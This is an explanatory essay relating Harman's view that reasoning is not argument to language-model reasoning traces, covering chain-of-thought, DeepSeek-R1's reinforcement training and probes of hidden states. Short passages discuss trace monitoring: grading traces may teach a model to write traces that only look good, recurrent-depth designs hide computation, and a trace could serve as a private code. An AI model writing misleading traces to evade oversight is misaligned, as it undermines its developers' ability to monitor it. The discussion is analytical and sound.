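# Reasoning and Argument in Language Model Traces

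## What are reasoning, argument and a language model's trace?

Reasoning is the process by which someone revises their beliefs, intentions and plans. An argument is a structure of propositions in which someone offers premises to support a conclusion, and a proof is an argument in which every step follows. People easily confuse reasoning with argument because the word "reasoning" covers both. For example, "the judge's reasoning" can mean the thinking the judge did about a case or the argument written in the ruling.

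The American philosopher Gilbert Harman insisted on distinguishing reasoning from argument. In *Notes on Practical Reasoning*, Harman (2011) reserves the word "reasoning" for something people do, and warns against confusing that process with its product, such as a written text. A person's view consists of the beliefs, intentions and plans they hold at a time. Reasoning typically changes the view a little, by adding some things and dropping others, though it sometimes leaves it unchanged. Implication belongs with argument. It is a relation between propositions (if these are true, so is that), and it holds whether or not anyone draws the inference.

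This distinction now also applies to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many current models write a long step-by-step text before they answer a hard question. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, a reasoning trace or a trace. The model then gives the user its final answer. A trace reads like someone working through a problem, and parts of it also read like an argument for the answer.

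For a small example, take the question of how many primes lie between 20 and 40. A model's trace might run:

> 23, 27, 29, 31, 37, so five. Wait, 27 = 3 × 9, drop it. Four.

A proof that the answer is four looks different:

> Every even number in the range is divisible by 2. Of the odd numbers, 21, 27, 33 and 39 are divisible by 3, and 25 and 35 are divisible by 5. That leaves 23, 29, 31 and 37. None of these is divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which is enough to show that a number below 49 is prime. So there are four primes.

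The limit is 49 because every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, and the next prime after 5 is 7, whose square is 49. Both texts give the answer four. The trace adds 27 to the list and later removes it, and gives no reason for leaving out 33.

### How a model produces a trace

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its basic operation, as Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain, is to compute a probability for each possible next token given all the tokens so far:

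$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \dots, \text{token}_{i-1})$$

After "To be or not to", for instance, the token "be" should get a high probability.

One such computation is a pass through the network. The network turns each token of the input into a list of numbers and then updates these lists layer by layer. At every layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, giving more weight to the more relevant tokens. This is how the list for "it" can come to include information about whatever "it" refers to. The list for a given token at a given layer is called a hidden state. The network uses the last token's hidden state after the final layer to compute the probability of each possible next token, and the software running the model picks one.

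Then the whole thing starts again on a text that is one token longer. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as a recursion. Let $S_0$ be the user's input, let $\mathcal{M}$ be one pass through the network (including the choice of a token), and let $\oplus$ mean "append". Then

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k)$$

In the primes example, some $S_k$ ends in "so five." The network runs on the question plus everything up to that point and outputs "Wait". The next pass has "Wait" in its input, and so on until the final answer is complete. The recursion only appends, so when the trace reaches "drop it", the 27 stays, and every later pass takes in both the 27 and the words that retract it.

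The tokens are also the only thing that persists from one pass to the next, a point that Levy and colleagues emphasize. Real systems do keep intermediate results in a key-value cache, but only to save work, since the network could recompute them all from the tokens. A later pass still has more to go on than a human reader, who has only the words. The network recomputes the hidden states at all the earlier tokens, or fetches the relevant parts from the cache, and attention can draw on them. So if the hidden states at "27" carry some sign that 27 is not prime, later passes can use it before the trace mentions it.

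A standard network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of a calculation it can do in sequence in one pass. Writing an intermediate result in a token helps because the next pass can start from it. Millière and Buckner point out that this lets models solve inherently serial problems that they can't solve in a single pass.

Levy and colleagues compare a language model to someone who is solving a problem on a whiteboard, but whose memory resets every ten seconds and who may add only one word each time. This person would write down whatever they needed for the next round, perhaps in private abbreviations, and leave out much of their mental work. A visitor who read the board could easily misunderstand how they had solved the problem. The analogy explains well why the tokens matter. It also shows that a model could use its tokens as a code, but experiments are needed to determine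 how far real traces depart from their plain English meaning.

The amount of work in a pass also depends on the network's design. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reported that OpenAI had built part of its Astra model with recurrent depth, also known as looped transformers. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* says the likely design applies the same pass to an input several times before producing a token. More of the computation then happens in hidden states, which nobody can read as text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues replied that they had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. If that is the design, the recursion above still describes Astra, with an $\mathcal{M}$ that does more on each round.

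### Where traces come from

Language models produce the trace and the final answer by the same mechanism, so the split between them comes from how people have prompted and trained the models.

The idea of having models write out intermediate steps has several origins. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) mentions earlier work on "scratchpads", in which models wrote out intermediate computations, mostly for tasks involving programs. The version that became popular was a prompting method. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) typically put eight examples with written-out steps before a question, and the model then wrote steps for the new question too. In one question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example in the prompt gave only an answer. When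 the example included steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. On a standard set of math word problems, the method more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models but did not help small ones.

Wei and colleagues also tried putting the steps after the answer, and accuracy was about the same as with no steps. We would expect this if the steps helped the model reach its answer, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that they only justified an answer the model could have given without them. But the experiment used 2022 models on short word problems, and it measured whether the text helped, not whether it correctly described what happened inside the network.

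The name "chain of thought" obscures an ambiguity. Wei and colleagues, who coined the name, note that the text resembles a solution and can be read as one. They preferred "chain of thought" because the text mimics a step-by-step thought process, and because solutions and explanations usually come after the answer.

Developers then began to train models to write traces without any such prompt. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* dates these "reasoning models" from OpenAI's o1 in 2024. A model first learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, and developers then usually train it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The training to write traces comes after this and uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and the training procedure makes the successful attempts more likely.

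The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually full account of how this works. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes a model called R1-Zero, which skipped the conversational stage. Its prompt asked for a reasoning process first and an answer second, each between its own pair of tags. For each question the model produced 16 attempts. A simple program compared each final answer with the known one (or, for programming problems, ran the code on test cases) and gave a reward for correctness, plus a reward for using the tags. The procedure then scored each attempt against the rest of its group:

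$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$ and $G$ is the number of attempts. If 12 of 16 attempts at the primes question end in "four" and the other 4 in "five", then, ignoring the reward for tags, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt therefore scores about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. Training raises the probability of the correct attempts and lowers that of the wrong ones.

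The score applies to the whole attempt. If the trace with the 27 in it is among the twelve correct attempts, the slip and the premature "so five" get the same credit as the correction. The reward doesn't show which step led to the right answer, or whether any did.

Even so, the method raised R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's traces grew much longer during training, and at one point "wait" suddenly became far more common in them. In one trace, the model is partway through an equation with nested square roots when it writes "Wait, wait. Wait." and starts over. *DeepSeek-R1* presents this as the model learning to rethink. That may be right, but the reward depended only on the answer and the tags, so training did not require a "wait" to mark an actual change of approach inside the network.

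R1-Zero, the pure case, produced traces that were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore added training stages for R1, the model it released for general use. It first trained the model on thousands of example traces in a conversational, human-like style. It also added a reward for the share of words in the target language, which made the traces more readable but slightly reduced performance. For general requests, it scored helpfulness on the final summary alone but checked the entire response, including the trace, for harmful content. DeepSeek selected for the human-like style that may reassure readers of R1's traces.

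Training for reasoning still relies mainly on rewarding the final answer. *VeriGate* (2026) describes this as typical for problems with checkable answers, and contrasts it with process rewards, where a second model scores each intermediate step. Process rewards give more detailed feedback, but the scoring model can be wrong, and the model in training can learn to exploit those errors.

Developers who want to read traces for signs of misbehaviour have another reason not to grade them, because grading may teach a model to write traces that merely look good. But developers sometimes grade traces by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function while it was training Claude Mythos. The same error affected two other Claude models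 and went unnoticed for a long time. So it is safer to say that developers train reasoning models largely, rather than only, by rewarding the final answer.

This training also gives the trace and the final answer different functions. The answer has to present a solution to the user, but Levy and colleagues observe that when only the answer is rewarded, the trace only has to help produce it. Users often never see the full trace, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw traces of their reasoning models. Quanta Magazine notes that the "chain of thought" OpenAI released for a celebrated mathematical proof in 2026 was a rewritten summary, produced by two human experts with the help of another model. Such a summary is even further removed than the raw trace from whatever the network did.

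Researchers disagree sharply about what the raw text is. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the model behind that proof reasons as a human would. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls traces "mumblings", which may trigger something useful in the model without describing any reasoning. On some philosophical accounts, only a being with beliefs or intentions to revise can reason, and Millière and Buckner report that it is controversial whether language models have either.

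In the trace about the primes, "drop it" may record a change that took place in the network at that point, in which case at least that part of the trace is a record of a process. Or the network may have already reached the answer four, and the slip and its correction are text that leads convincingly to it, which would make the trace a justification. The trace might also be both.

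## Why did Gilbert Harman say that reasoning is not argument or proof?

Harman thought that philosophers often confuse two subjects, logic and the study of how people change their minds. Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, asks whether logic has a special role in reasoning or is just a science like physics with a more abstract subject matter. Logic would obviously have a special role if reasoning were arguing by the rules of logic, but the answer is much less clear if reasoning is a change in view. Harman (1986), in *Change in View*, develops this idea into a general theory.

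### Why implications are not instructions

Logicians call modus ponens a "rule of inference" and often phrase it as an instruction to infer *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*". Harman considers this wording misleading. Properly stated, modus ponens is the principle that *p* and "if *p* then *q*" together imply *q*. This principle holds without exception, and it is about propositions rather than what anyone should believe.

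Suppose Ben believes that Anna is at home whenever her car is in the drive, and he can see it there. These two beliefs imply that she is at home, and on most days he should conclude that she is. But today Anna has just phoned him from her office. Ben should now give up the belief that she is always at home when her car is there, since it seems she sometimes takes the bus. Modus ponens is still valid, but it doesn't settle whether Ben should accept the conclusion or drop a premise, so any rule of belief revision modelled on it can only hold other things being equal.

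Reasoning that drops a belief can be hard to represent as an argument. An argument ends in a conclusion, and Ben could construct an argument that Anna is sometimes out when her car is there. But people also stop believing things without coming to believe the opposite. If Ben had found only an undated voicemail from Anna's office, he might have ended up with no opinion about where she was. Harman noted in 2011 that it is awkward to speak of a "conclusion" in such cases, or to say that the person has "inferred" something.

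A further argument applies even when no beliefs conflict. Every belief has infinitely many consequences. "Anna is at work" implies "Anna is at work or there are tigers in the garden", and any other statement could replace the one about tigers. Someone who tried to infer as many of these consequences as possible would waste their time and fill their memory with trivialities. Harman calls the principle against doing this clutter avoidance. It applies to explicit beliefs, which are the ones a person has stored. People believe far more things implicitly, such as that 10,001 + 1 = 10,002, because they follow obviously from explicit beliefs, and these implicit beliefs produce no clutter. In a chapter of *Change in View* reprinted in 2008, Harman treats explicit belief as all-or-nothing and implicit belief as a matter of degree, depending on how easily the person could infer what is believed.

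Harman thinks that the rule "Avoid inconsistency!", which might seem to give logic a negative role in reasoning, also has exceptions. When someone discovers that their beliefs conflict but sees no easy way to repair them, or has no time to look for one, it can be sensible to keep all the beliefs and try not to draw further conclusions from the contradiction. Harman recommends this to most ordinary people who meet a paradox. Hartry Field's contribution to Field and Milne's *The Normative Role of Logic* (2009) gives an example from physics. Classical electrodynamics leads to absurdities when combined with accepted background assumptions, yet a physicist who doesn't know the best way to fix this can reasonably think that each claim is probably right.

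Harman also argues that a rational person should hold inconsistent beliefs. We are all fallible, so each of us ought to believe that at least one of our beliefs is false. That belief is false if all our others are true, so they can't all be true together. Philosophers call a version of this the preface paradox, in which an author believes every claim in a book but writes in the preface that the book probably contains an error.

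On Harman's account, people don't have to believe everything their beliefs imply. If they did, anyone with one contradiction in their beliefs would have to believe every proposition, because in classical logic a contradiction implies every proposition. Tanaka describes Harman's distinction as orthodox among philosophers and logicians, but argues against it. Tanaka thinks paraconsistent logicians, who deny that a contradiction implies everything, should reject the distinction.

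The arguments so far are strong against simple rules, such as "believe whatever your beliefs imply", but they leave room for more careful ones. Harman concedes that, other things being equal, people should avoid inconsistency. But he adds that the same is true of any beliefs they know can't all be true, whether the reason is logical, chemical or geological. He leaves open whether logic is involved even in the chemical and geological cases, because if Ben knows that chemistry rules out some combination of his beliefs, then that combination is logically inconsistent with his beliefs about chemistry.

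### Conservatism and coherence

Harman's account of what reasoning follows instead of the rules of logic has two main parts, conservatism and coherence. A conservative reasoner changes their view only for a positive reason, and then changes as little as they can. A reasoner who seeks coherence tries to avoid conflicts among their beliefs and to explain more of what they believe. Ben could keep his general belief about the car by supposing that someone imitated Anna's voice on the phone, but he would have to add a strange belief and leave the imitator's motives unexplained. Conservatism can also conflict with coherence. Harman thinks some inconsistency is tolerable for this reason, because removing a contradiction may require giving up too many beliefs.

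Feldman (1989), reviewing *Change in View*, lists the book's more specific principles. Besides clutter avoidance, they include an interest condition, by which people should add a belief only if they are interested in whether it is true. Under the "get back" principle, people shouldn't give up a belief that they can immediately and rationally reinstate. For instance, Ben can't solve his problem by ceasing to believe that the car is in the drive, because one look out of the window would restore the belief. People should also make the smallest change that the other principles allow, measured by the number of explicit beliefs added plus the number dropped.

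Harman's theory is less precise about coherence. Feldman points out that Harman says what connects two beliefs, mainly that one explains the other, but not how to measure the coherence of a whole view. Overall coherence might depend on the number of connections or on the proportion of beliefs that have them. Without a measure, the theory often doesn't determine which of two possible revisions is better.

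Harman's conservatism also means that people needn't keep track of their original reasons for a belief. They usually can't remember them, and trying to would produce more clutter. So people may keep a belief unless they come to think that their reasons for it were no good. Feldman considers this too permissive. He has forgotten how he first learned that Mario Cuomo is the governor of New York, but he has a current justification, since he is generally right about prominent politicians and nobody has corrected him. But if he believed next Sunday would be sunny, and had neither a forecast nor any reason to trust his memory of one, the belief would be unjustified. This objection seems right, and it counts against Harman's conservatism but not against his distinction between reasoning and argument.

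An alternative to Harman's theory is that people hold beliefs to various degrees and update them by the laws of probability. Harman objects that finite creatures can't do this except in special cases, because the memory and computation required grow exponentially with the number of propositions. Just 100 propositions have more than 10³⁰ possible combinations of true and false. Millgram (1991), in *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, uses Harman's arguments of this sort to illustrate the pitfalls of objecting that a method is too hard to carry out. One pitfall is overlooking that an ideal too hard to reach can still be worth approximating.

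The 1984 paper sets plans aside, but Harman's theory also covers them. If Mary intends to meet Bob at his house and learns that he won't be there, she should change her plan. Planning differs from working out what is true. Wanting something to happen can be a reason to bring it about, but never a reason to believe that it has happened. If Mary has several equally good routes, she may pick one arbitrarily, but Bob may not arbitrarily believe that she took one of them. Some philosophers, including Thomas Nagel, treat a decision as a belief about what one ought to do, which would make practical reasoning end in a proposition, as an argument does. Harman rejects this view because it leaves out reasoning that changes intentions directly.

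### A linear argument can come from a parallel process

In the 2011 notes, Harman warns that the order of the sentences in a written argument is weak evidence of the order of the process that produced it. He thinks reasoning almost certainly involves "parallel constraint satisfaction", in which many beliefs adjust to one another at once.

The philosopher Paul Thagard has built computer models of this process in which each consideration is a node in a network. Nodes excite or inhibit one another through their connections, and activity spreads until the network settles. When the evidence is balanced, a slight change can set off others that lead to a clear conclusion. Harman compares this to the Necker cube, a line drawing that people see as a cube facing one way or the other but never as something in between.

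The legal scholar Dan Simon and colleagues tested the idea with simulated trials. They first asked people general questions, such as how far to trust a certain kind of eyewitness identification, or whether posting on a computer bulletin board is more like writing in a newspaper or talking on the telephone. The same people then considered a difficult case that depended on these questions. They disagreed about the verdict, but both sides ended up very confident. Their answers to the general questions had also changed, as Thagard's model predicts. For example, a juror who came to believe the eyewitness in the case would come to trust such identifications more in general.

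In an argument for the verdict, the general opinion would be a premise. The juror might write that identifications of this kind are reliable, that the witness identified the defendant, and that the defendant is therefore guilty. This could be a good argument, but the juror would be confident in the premise partly because they had accepted the conclusion, and nobody could tell this from the text.

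The experiments are good evidence that people adjust premises and conclusions to each other, but weaker evidence that they make these adjustments in parallel, because a process that went back and forth between the beliefs one at a time could lead to the same changes. Either way, the order of the finished argument doesn't reliably show the order of the reasoning.

In *Moral Reasoning*, the outline of a talk, Harman (2011) adds that the conclusion of someone's reasoning need not be the conclusion of the associated argument. For example, a detective infers from muddy footprints that the gardener came in through the window. The explanation the detective accepts runs the other way, from the gardener's coming in to the footprints, so the detective's conclusion is a premise of the explanatory argument. Harman also thinks that most reasoning has no associated argument. People are bad at constructing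 such arguments, which is why universities offer logic courses to first-year students.

Harman writes in his outline that when someone challenges a judgment, people typically invent reasons for it on the spot. If those reasons turn out to be inadequate, he says, they tend to invent others and keep the judgment. The psychologist Hugo Mercier thinks public justification has more influence. He argues that people who fail to defend a judgment must change their minds or risk looking unreasonable. How often each happens is an empirical question, and the outline includes no experiments to settle it.

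Harman doubts that people can observe their own reasoning and report its real order. In the 2011 notes, he says it is unclear whether anyone is ever conscious of the activity of reasoning, as opposed to some of its intermediate and final results. He cites a long dispute in psychology about whether people solve deductive problems by applying rules or by building mental models of the situation. Both sides assume that they need clever experiments to find out, whereas if people could observe their own reasoning, researchers could simply ask them.

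Harman argues that someone can consciously imagine an argument in words without being conscious of the process that leads to those words, which is his reply to the objection that people often seem to think in words. Similarly, the words in a language model's trace may not reveal the process that produced them. But Harman allows that people are conscious of intermediate upshots of their reasoning, so a person's inner monologue could still contain evidence of how their thinking went.

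### How arguments help people reason

Harman accepted that proofs and calculations help people to change their views, but he wanted to know how. He objects that one natural answer, that people want true beliefs, is circular. According to that answer, if *A* and *B* are true and together imply *C*, then *C* is true, so anyone who believes *A* and *B* and cares about *C* has a reason to believe *C*. But to get from "*A* and *B* are true, and they imply *C*" to "*C* is true", a person must already be able to move from premises to what they imply, and that is the ability the answer was supposed to explain.

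Lewis Carroll told a story about this problem in 1895. Achilles tries to get a tortoise to accept a conclusion, *Z*. The tortoise accepts *A* and *B*, and also accepts that if *A* and *B* are true then *Z* is true, but won't accept *Z*. Achilles keeps adding premises of this kind, and the tortoise accepts each one but still won't draw the conclusion. Philosophers sometimes take the story to show that logic must contain rules of inference as well as truths. Harman instead concludes that the tortoise lacks a disposition to draw conclusions. People need such dispositions for every kind of inference, so he thinks the story doesn't show anything special about logic.

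Harman says that implications help in reasoning because they can provide explanations. Someone who sees that *C* follows from things they believe can come to understand why *C* is true, which makes their view more coherent.

Harman considers an objection based on an example by the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger. The height of a flagpole and the angle of the sun explain the length of the pole's shadow. Someone can also calculate the height from the shadow's length and the sun's angle. The objection is that this argument leads a person to accept its conclusion without explaining why the pole is that high. Harman replies that the calculation does explain why it is *true* that the pole is that high, though not what caused it to be. Mathematical explanations are of this kind, since nothing causes there to be no greatest prime number. One of Harman's daughters gave another such explanation when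 she told him that Aaron was her cousin "because his father is your brother".

Harman admits he isn't happy with this terminology, and the reply stretches the word "explain". If every calculation explains its result, saying that implications help because they explain is close to saying that they help because people understand them. He settles for the safer claim that arguments and explanations both connect propositions in ways that can make a view more coherent.

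### The attempt to give logic a special role

On this account, implication is useful to reasoning, but logic is only one source of implications. Harman felt, "perhaps irrationally", that logic must have some special connection with reasoning, and most of the 1984 paper describes his attempt to find it.

The attempt to find a special role for logic starts from the fact that a long proof breaks down into obvious steps. Some implications must therefore be immediately intelligible, and logic would have a special role if these were the logical implications. To test this, Harman needed a way to identify logical implications that didn't depend on whether people found them obvious. For example, "Today is Friday, so tomorrow is Saturday" is obvious, but it isn't clear whether it is a logical implication.

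Harman turned to grammar because, on a traditional view, a logical implication depends on the grammatical form of the sentences and a few special words, the logical constants, such as "and" and "if". W. V. Quine had suggested that logical constants belong to small classes of words that rarely gain new members, whereas names and predicates belong to large classes that grow all the time. But grammar alone did not settle which words are logical constants. One analysis of English might treat "today" and "tomorrow" as constants in a logic of tense, while another might use ordinary logic with a separate theory of time.

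Harman therefore considered a bolder hypothesis, that all immediately intelligible implications expressed in language are logical. Any obvious implication would then either be logical or follow logically with the help of an obvious unstated assumption. Psychologists could test an analysis of English by measuring how easily people recognise different implications.

The hypothesis failed on two ordinary patterns, "S knows that P, so P" and "It is true that P, so P". People find these implications obvious however complicated P is. But "know" belongs to the same large class of words as "believe", "hope" and "fear", and "true" belongs to the same large class as "probable" and "surprising", so neither is a logical constant by the grammatical test. The implications would therefore have to depend on unstated assumptions about knowledge and truth.

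People can have only finitely many explicit beliefs, so these assumptions would have to form a finite theory. Classical first-order logic allows general statements about all people or all numbers, but not statements that begin "For all P", where P stands for a whole sentence. A finite theory would therefore have to connect "S knows that P" with P through the parts of P, by an argument that gets longer as P gets more complicated. The implication should then quickly become less obvious for more complicated sentences, but it doesn't.

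A second-order logic would solve this by allowing the assumption "For all P, if someone knows that P, then P". Two short steps would then be enough for any P. But Harman doubts that English can express this assumption. The closest ordinary sentence is "If someone knows something, it is so", but "it is so" just means "it is true", and the word "true" was part of the problem.

So Harman concluded that some immediately obvious implications are not logical. Without the bold hypothesis, he could no longer use people's sense of what is obvious to choose between analyses of English, and he had no way to say where logic ends. He ends the paper by admitting that the attempt failed and that he can't say whether another might succeed.

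Harman's explanation of how arguments help people reason doesn't depend on the part that failed. Seeing an implication can make a view more coherent whether or not the implication is logical. Feldman reports that in *Change in View*, Harman gives the special role to the psychological notions of immediate implication and immediate inconsistency.

### Is logic a norm for thought?

Critics have challenged both Harman's definition of reasoning and his doubts about logic. In *The Relevance of Logic to Reasoning and Belief Revision*, William Max Knorpp (1997) argues that reasoning is not always a matter of revising beliefs and that logic is of the utmost relevance to both reasoning and belief revision.

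The objection to the definition has some force, because someone can work out what would follow from a supposition they don't believe, or go through a familiar proof again for pleasure. Harman can deal with many such cases. A person who explores a supposition may form a new belief about what follows from it, and he allows that reasoning sometimes leaves a view unchanged. But then a change in view can't be what makes a process reasoning. Harman recognises that a change in view isn't enough either, because forgetting and brain injuries also change people's beliefs. He admits that he doesn't know exactly how to separate reasoning from other mental processes. Still, going through a proof is different from the proof itself, so the objection doesn't show that reasoning and argument are the same.

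Feldman found a gap in one of Harman's arguments about the relevance of logic. Harman considers a mild rule that people should believe the obvious logical consequences of their beliefs. He objects that a chain of obvious steps can lead to any consequence, however remote, so the rule would require people to believe all of them. But suppose *P* obviously implies *Q*, and *Q* obviously implies *R*, while the link from *P* to *R* is not obvious. The rule requires someone who believes only *P* to believe *Q*, but it doesn't require them to believe *R* until they actually believe *Q*. Feldman is right about this, although the rule would still clutter people's minds.

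Later defenders of logic have looked for better rules. In an influential unpublished 2004 paper, John MacFarlane called them bridge principles, because they connect facts about what implies what with norms about what to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* sets out MacFarlane's classification of 18 basic types. The types differ in whether they concern what people ought to believe, may believe or have some reason to believe, and in whether they concern believing a conclusion or only not disbelieving it.

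The types also differ in the scope of the "ought". Under a narrow-scope principle, if Ben believes the premises, he ought to believe the conclusion. Under a wide-scope principle, he ought not to believe the premises without believing the conclusion. Ben can satisfy the wide-scope principle by giving up a premise, so it avoids Harman's objection to treating modus ponens as a rule for belief.

Field combines a wide-scope principle with degrees of belief. Let $P(A)$ be a person's degree of belief in $A$, from 0 to 1. If $A_1, \dots, A_n$ together obviously imply $B$, then the person's degrees of belief should satisfy

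$$P(B) \geq P(A_1) + \dots + P(A_n) - (n-1)$$

Someone who believes each of two premises to degree 0.95 should therefore believe an obvious consequence of them to degree 0.9 or more. For an author who believes each of 100 claims to degree 0.99, the lower limit on belief that all of them are true is 99 − 99 = 0. The author can be nearly sure of each claim and still think the book contains an error, so the preface paradox is no longer a problem. To avoid clutter, Field applies the requirement only when the propositions are in question. Because the requirement covers only obvious implications, nobody has to recognise remote consequences.

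This is a serious answer to Harman's objections, but it may answer a different question from his. *Three ways in which logic might be normative* (Steinberger, 2019) distinguishes directives, which guide a person's choices, from evaluations, which set a standard of correctness, and appraisals, which concern praise and blame. Suppose you lend a friend your bicycle and the friend dies in an accident on the way to work. By a standard based only on consequences, lending the bicycle was wrong. But you are not to blame, and the standard couldn't have guided you, because you couldn't have known what would happen.

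Harman wanted directives, advice that people can follow as they revise their beliefs. Steinberger reads Field's later work as defending an evaluation, and MacFarlane as wavering between evaluations and appraisals. So Harman could be right that logic doesn't guide reasoning directly even if Field is right that it sets a standard for the resulting beliefs. Steinberger is more hopeful than Harman and sketches a directive that gives people reasons, of varying weight, to respect the implications they recognise. Even the defenders of logic have not agreed on a bridge principle. Orilia (2022), in *A new bridge principle for the normativity of logic*, rejects Steinberger's and proposes another.

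Harman's stronger claim, that logic has no special relevance to reasoning, therefore remains in dispute. His distinction between relations of implication and practices of inference is more secure, because bridge principles presuppose it. They connect implications with norms for belief, and so treat the two as different things. The philosopher Robert Brandom still builds on the distinction, and in his lecture *Logic and the Structure of Reasons* (2025) he credits Harman with the argument for it.

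## What could a change in view be in a language model?

If reasoning is a change in view, a language model can reason only if it has something that could count as a view. The main candidates are the model's weights, its hidden states, the text written so far, and the probability it assigns to each possible answer.

### Weights, hidden states and text

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine what the model computes from a given input. If a model believes that Paris is the capital of France, this is largely because of its weights. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) distinguishes two ways a model's beliefs might change. Training might change them by changing the weights, or the model might pick up new information from the text in a single conversation while the weights stay the same.

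A trace can only involve the latter kind of change. In the primes example, the weights are identical before and after "drop it", so if the weights were the whole view, no trace could contain a change in view. Training alters the weights, but by a formula that makes some outputs more likely and others less. That seems less like someone changing their mind than like forgetting or a brain injury, which Harman doesn't count as reasoning.

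Hidden states differ from token to token, so they are a more promising candidate. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, define a model's beliefs as the representations that emerge in its hidden states in response to an input. They gave two models false claims, for example that, according to an encyclopedia, the capital of France is New York, and let them reason before answering. To measure how strongly "Paris" and "New York" were represented, they copied hidden states from the reasoning into a separate run of the same model, had it describe what those states represented, and counted how often each city came up. The more strongly represented answer predicted the final one, and artificially strengthening one answer's representation steered the model to it with a success rate between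 67% and 85%.

A model can represent Paris without believing that Paris is the capital. It might represent Paris because it is rejecting that answer. The researchers reduced this problem by averaging over all the layers and tokens of the reasoning, but that average can't show when a view changed.

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, looked at the moment just after a model gives a wrong answer. They asked small models questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City", supplied a wrong answer that the model had produced earlier (Hillary Clinton), and let it continue. They used only answers that the model could recognise as wrong when asked a separate question, such as where Clinton was born. Even so, the models took back at most about a quarter of these answers.

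Yang and Jia then used a probe, a small classifier that reads information from hidden states, which they had trained on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones. Applied just after the model's own answer, it predicted rather poorly whether the answer was right, but much better whether the model would retract it. Pushing the hidden states in the "wrong answer" direction at that one token made the models retract over 70% of the time, and pushing them the other way almost eliminated retractions. So something in the hidden states works like a momentary assessment of the answer, and it can conflict with the same model's reply to a separate question.

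In a standard language model, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so later tokens can't change the hidden states at "27". If the model's view is its hidden states, a change in view would have to be a difference between the hidden states at "five" and those at "drop it".

The text written so far carries over from one pass to the next and has a large effect. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) reports that two Qwen3 models given only the last line of a trace scored within 2 percentage points of their scores with the whole trace, while removing that line lowered their scores by 2.9 to 8.5 points. A wrong conclusion in the trace often overrode the evidence. Longer exchanges can also shift what a model says about moral and political questions. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports a 54.7% shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs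 after ten rounds of discussion.

Still, a text contains many claims that nobody holds, such as a user's mistakes, quotations and the "so five" that is retracted later in the trace. The view also depends on the model reading the text. Two models could continue the same trace differently, and it would then be strange to attribute the same view to both just because they read the same text.

A more plausible holder of a view is an *instance*, meaning the weights together with a particular text. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how much the text matters. They had two models reason about cases, such as how likely it was that a certain player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf. For each case they sampled several pieces of reasoning from a model, and after each piece they asked the model several times for a probability. Typically, about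 half of the variation in these probabilities within a case depended on which piece of reasoning the model had written. The weights and the case were the same each time, so a different text led to a different stated view.

### The leaning towards an answer

Whatever the view consists of, there is a simple way to measure part of what it does. Stop the model after token $t$, make it answer immediately, and see how likely each answer is. Let $S_t$ be the question and the trace up to token $t$, and let $f$ be a short phrase that forces an answer, such as "Final answer:". The leaning towards answer $a$ is then

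$$p_t(a) = P(a \mid S_t \oplus f)$$

If an answer takes several tokens, its probability is the product of the probabilities of each token given the ones before it.

Here is how the leaning might develop in the primes example. The numbers are invented.

| The trace so far | four | five | other |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 23, 27, 29, 31, 37, | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| … so five. | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
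| … Wait, 27 = 3 × 9, | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| … drop it. Four. | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The leaning towards "five" rises after the first list, because the list has five numbers, and falls once the trace factors 27. On this measure, the change in view is the fall from 0.90 to 0.15, and most of it happens before the words "drop it". Changes in real traces can be more abrupt. In one case from *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), the probability of the answer jumped from 0.00 to 1.00 between two steps.

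The leaning is a useful measure, but it covers only a small part of what Harman means by a view. It leaves out reasons, for example. If the trace had continued after "Wait" with "the answer key says four", the leaning towards "four" might have risen to the same 0.80, but the model would have had a different basis for it.

The leaning also concerns only one question. A model that had mistakenly dropped 29 and kept 27 would lean towards "four" as well. Researchers could stop the trace and measure the model's leaning on whether 27 is prime, but they would need a new question for every belief they cared about.

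Changes of plan are an even harder case. Suppose a model starts by testing the numbers one at a time, then switches to crossing out all the multiples of 3. Harman would count this as a change in view, but the model's leaning towards "four" might stay the same.

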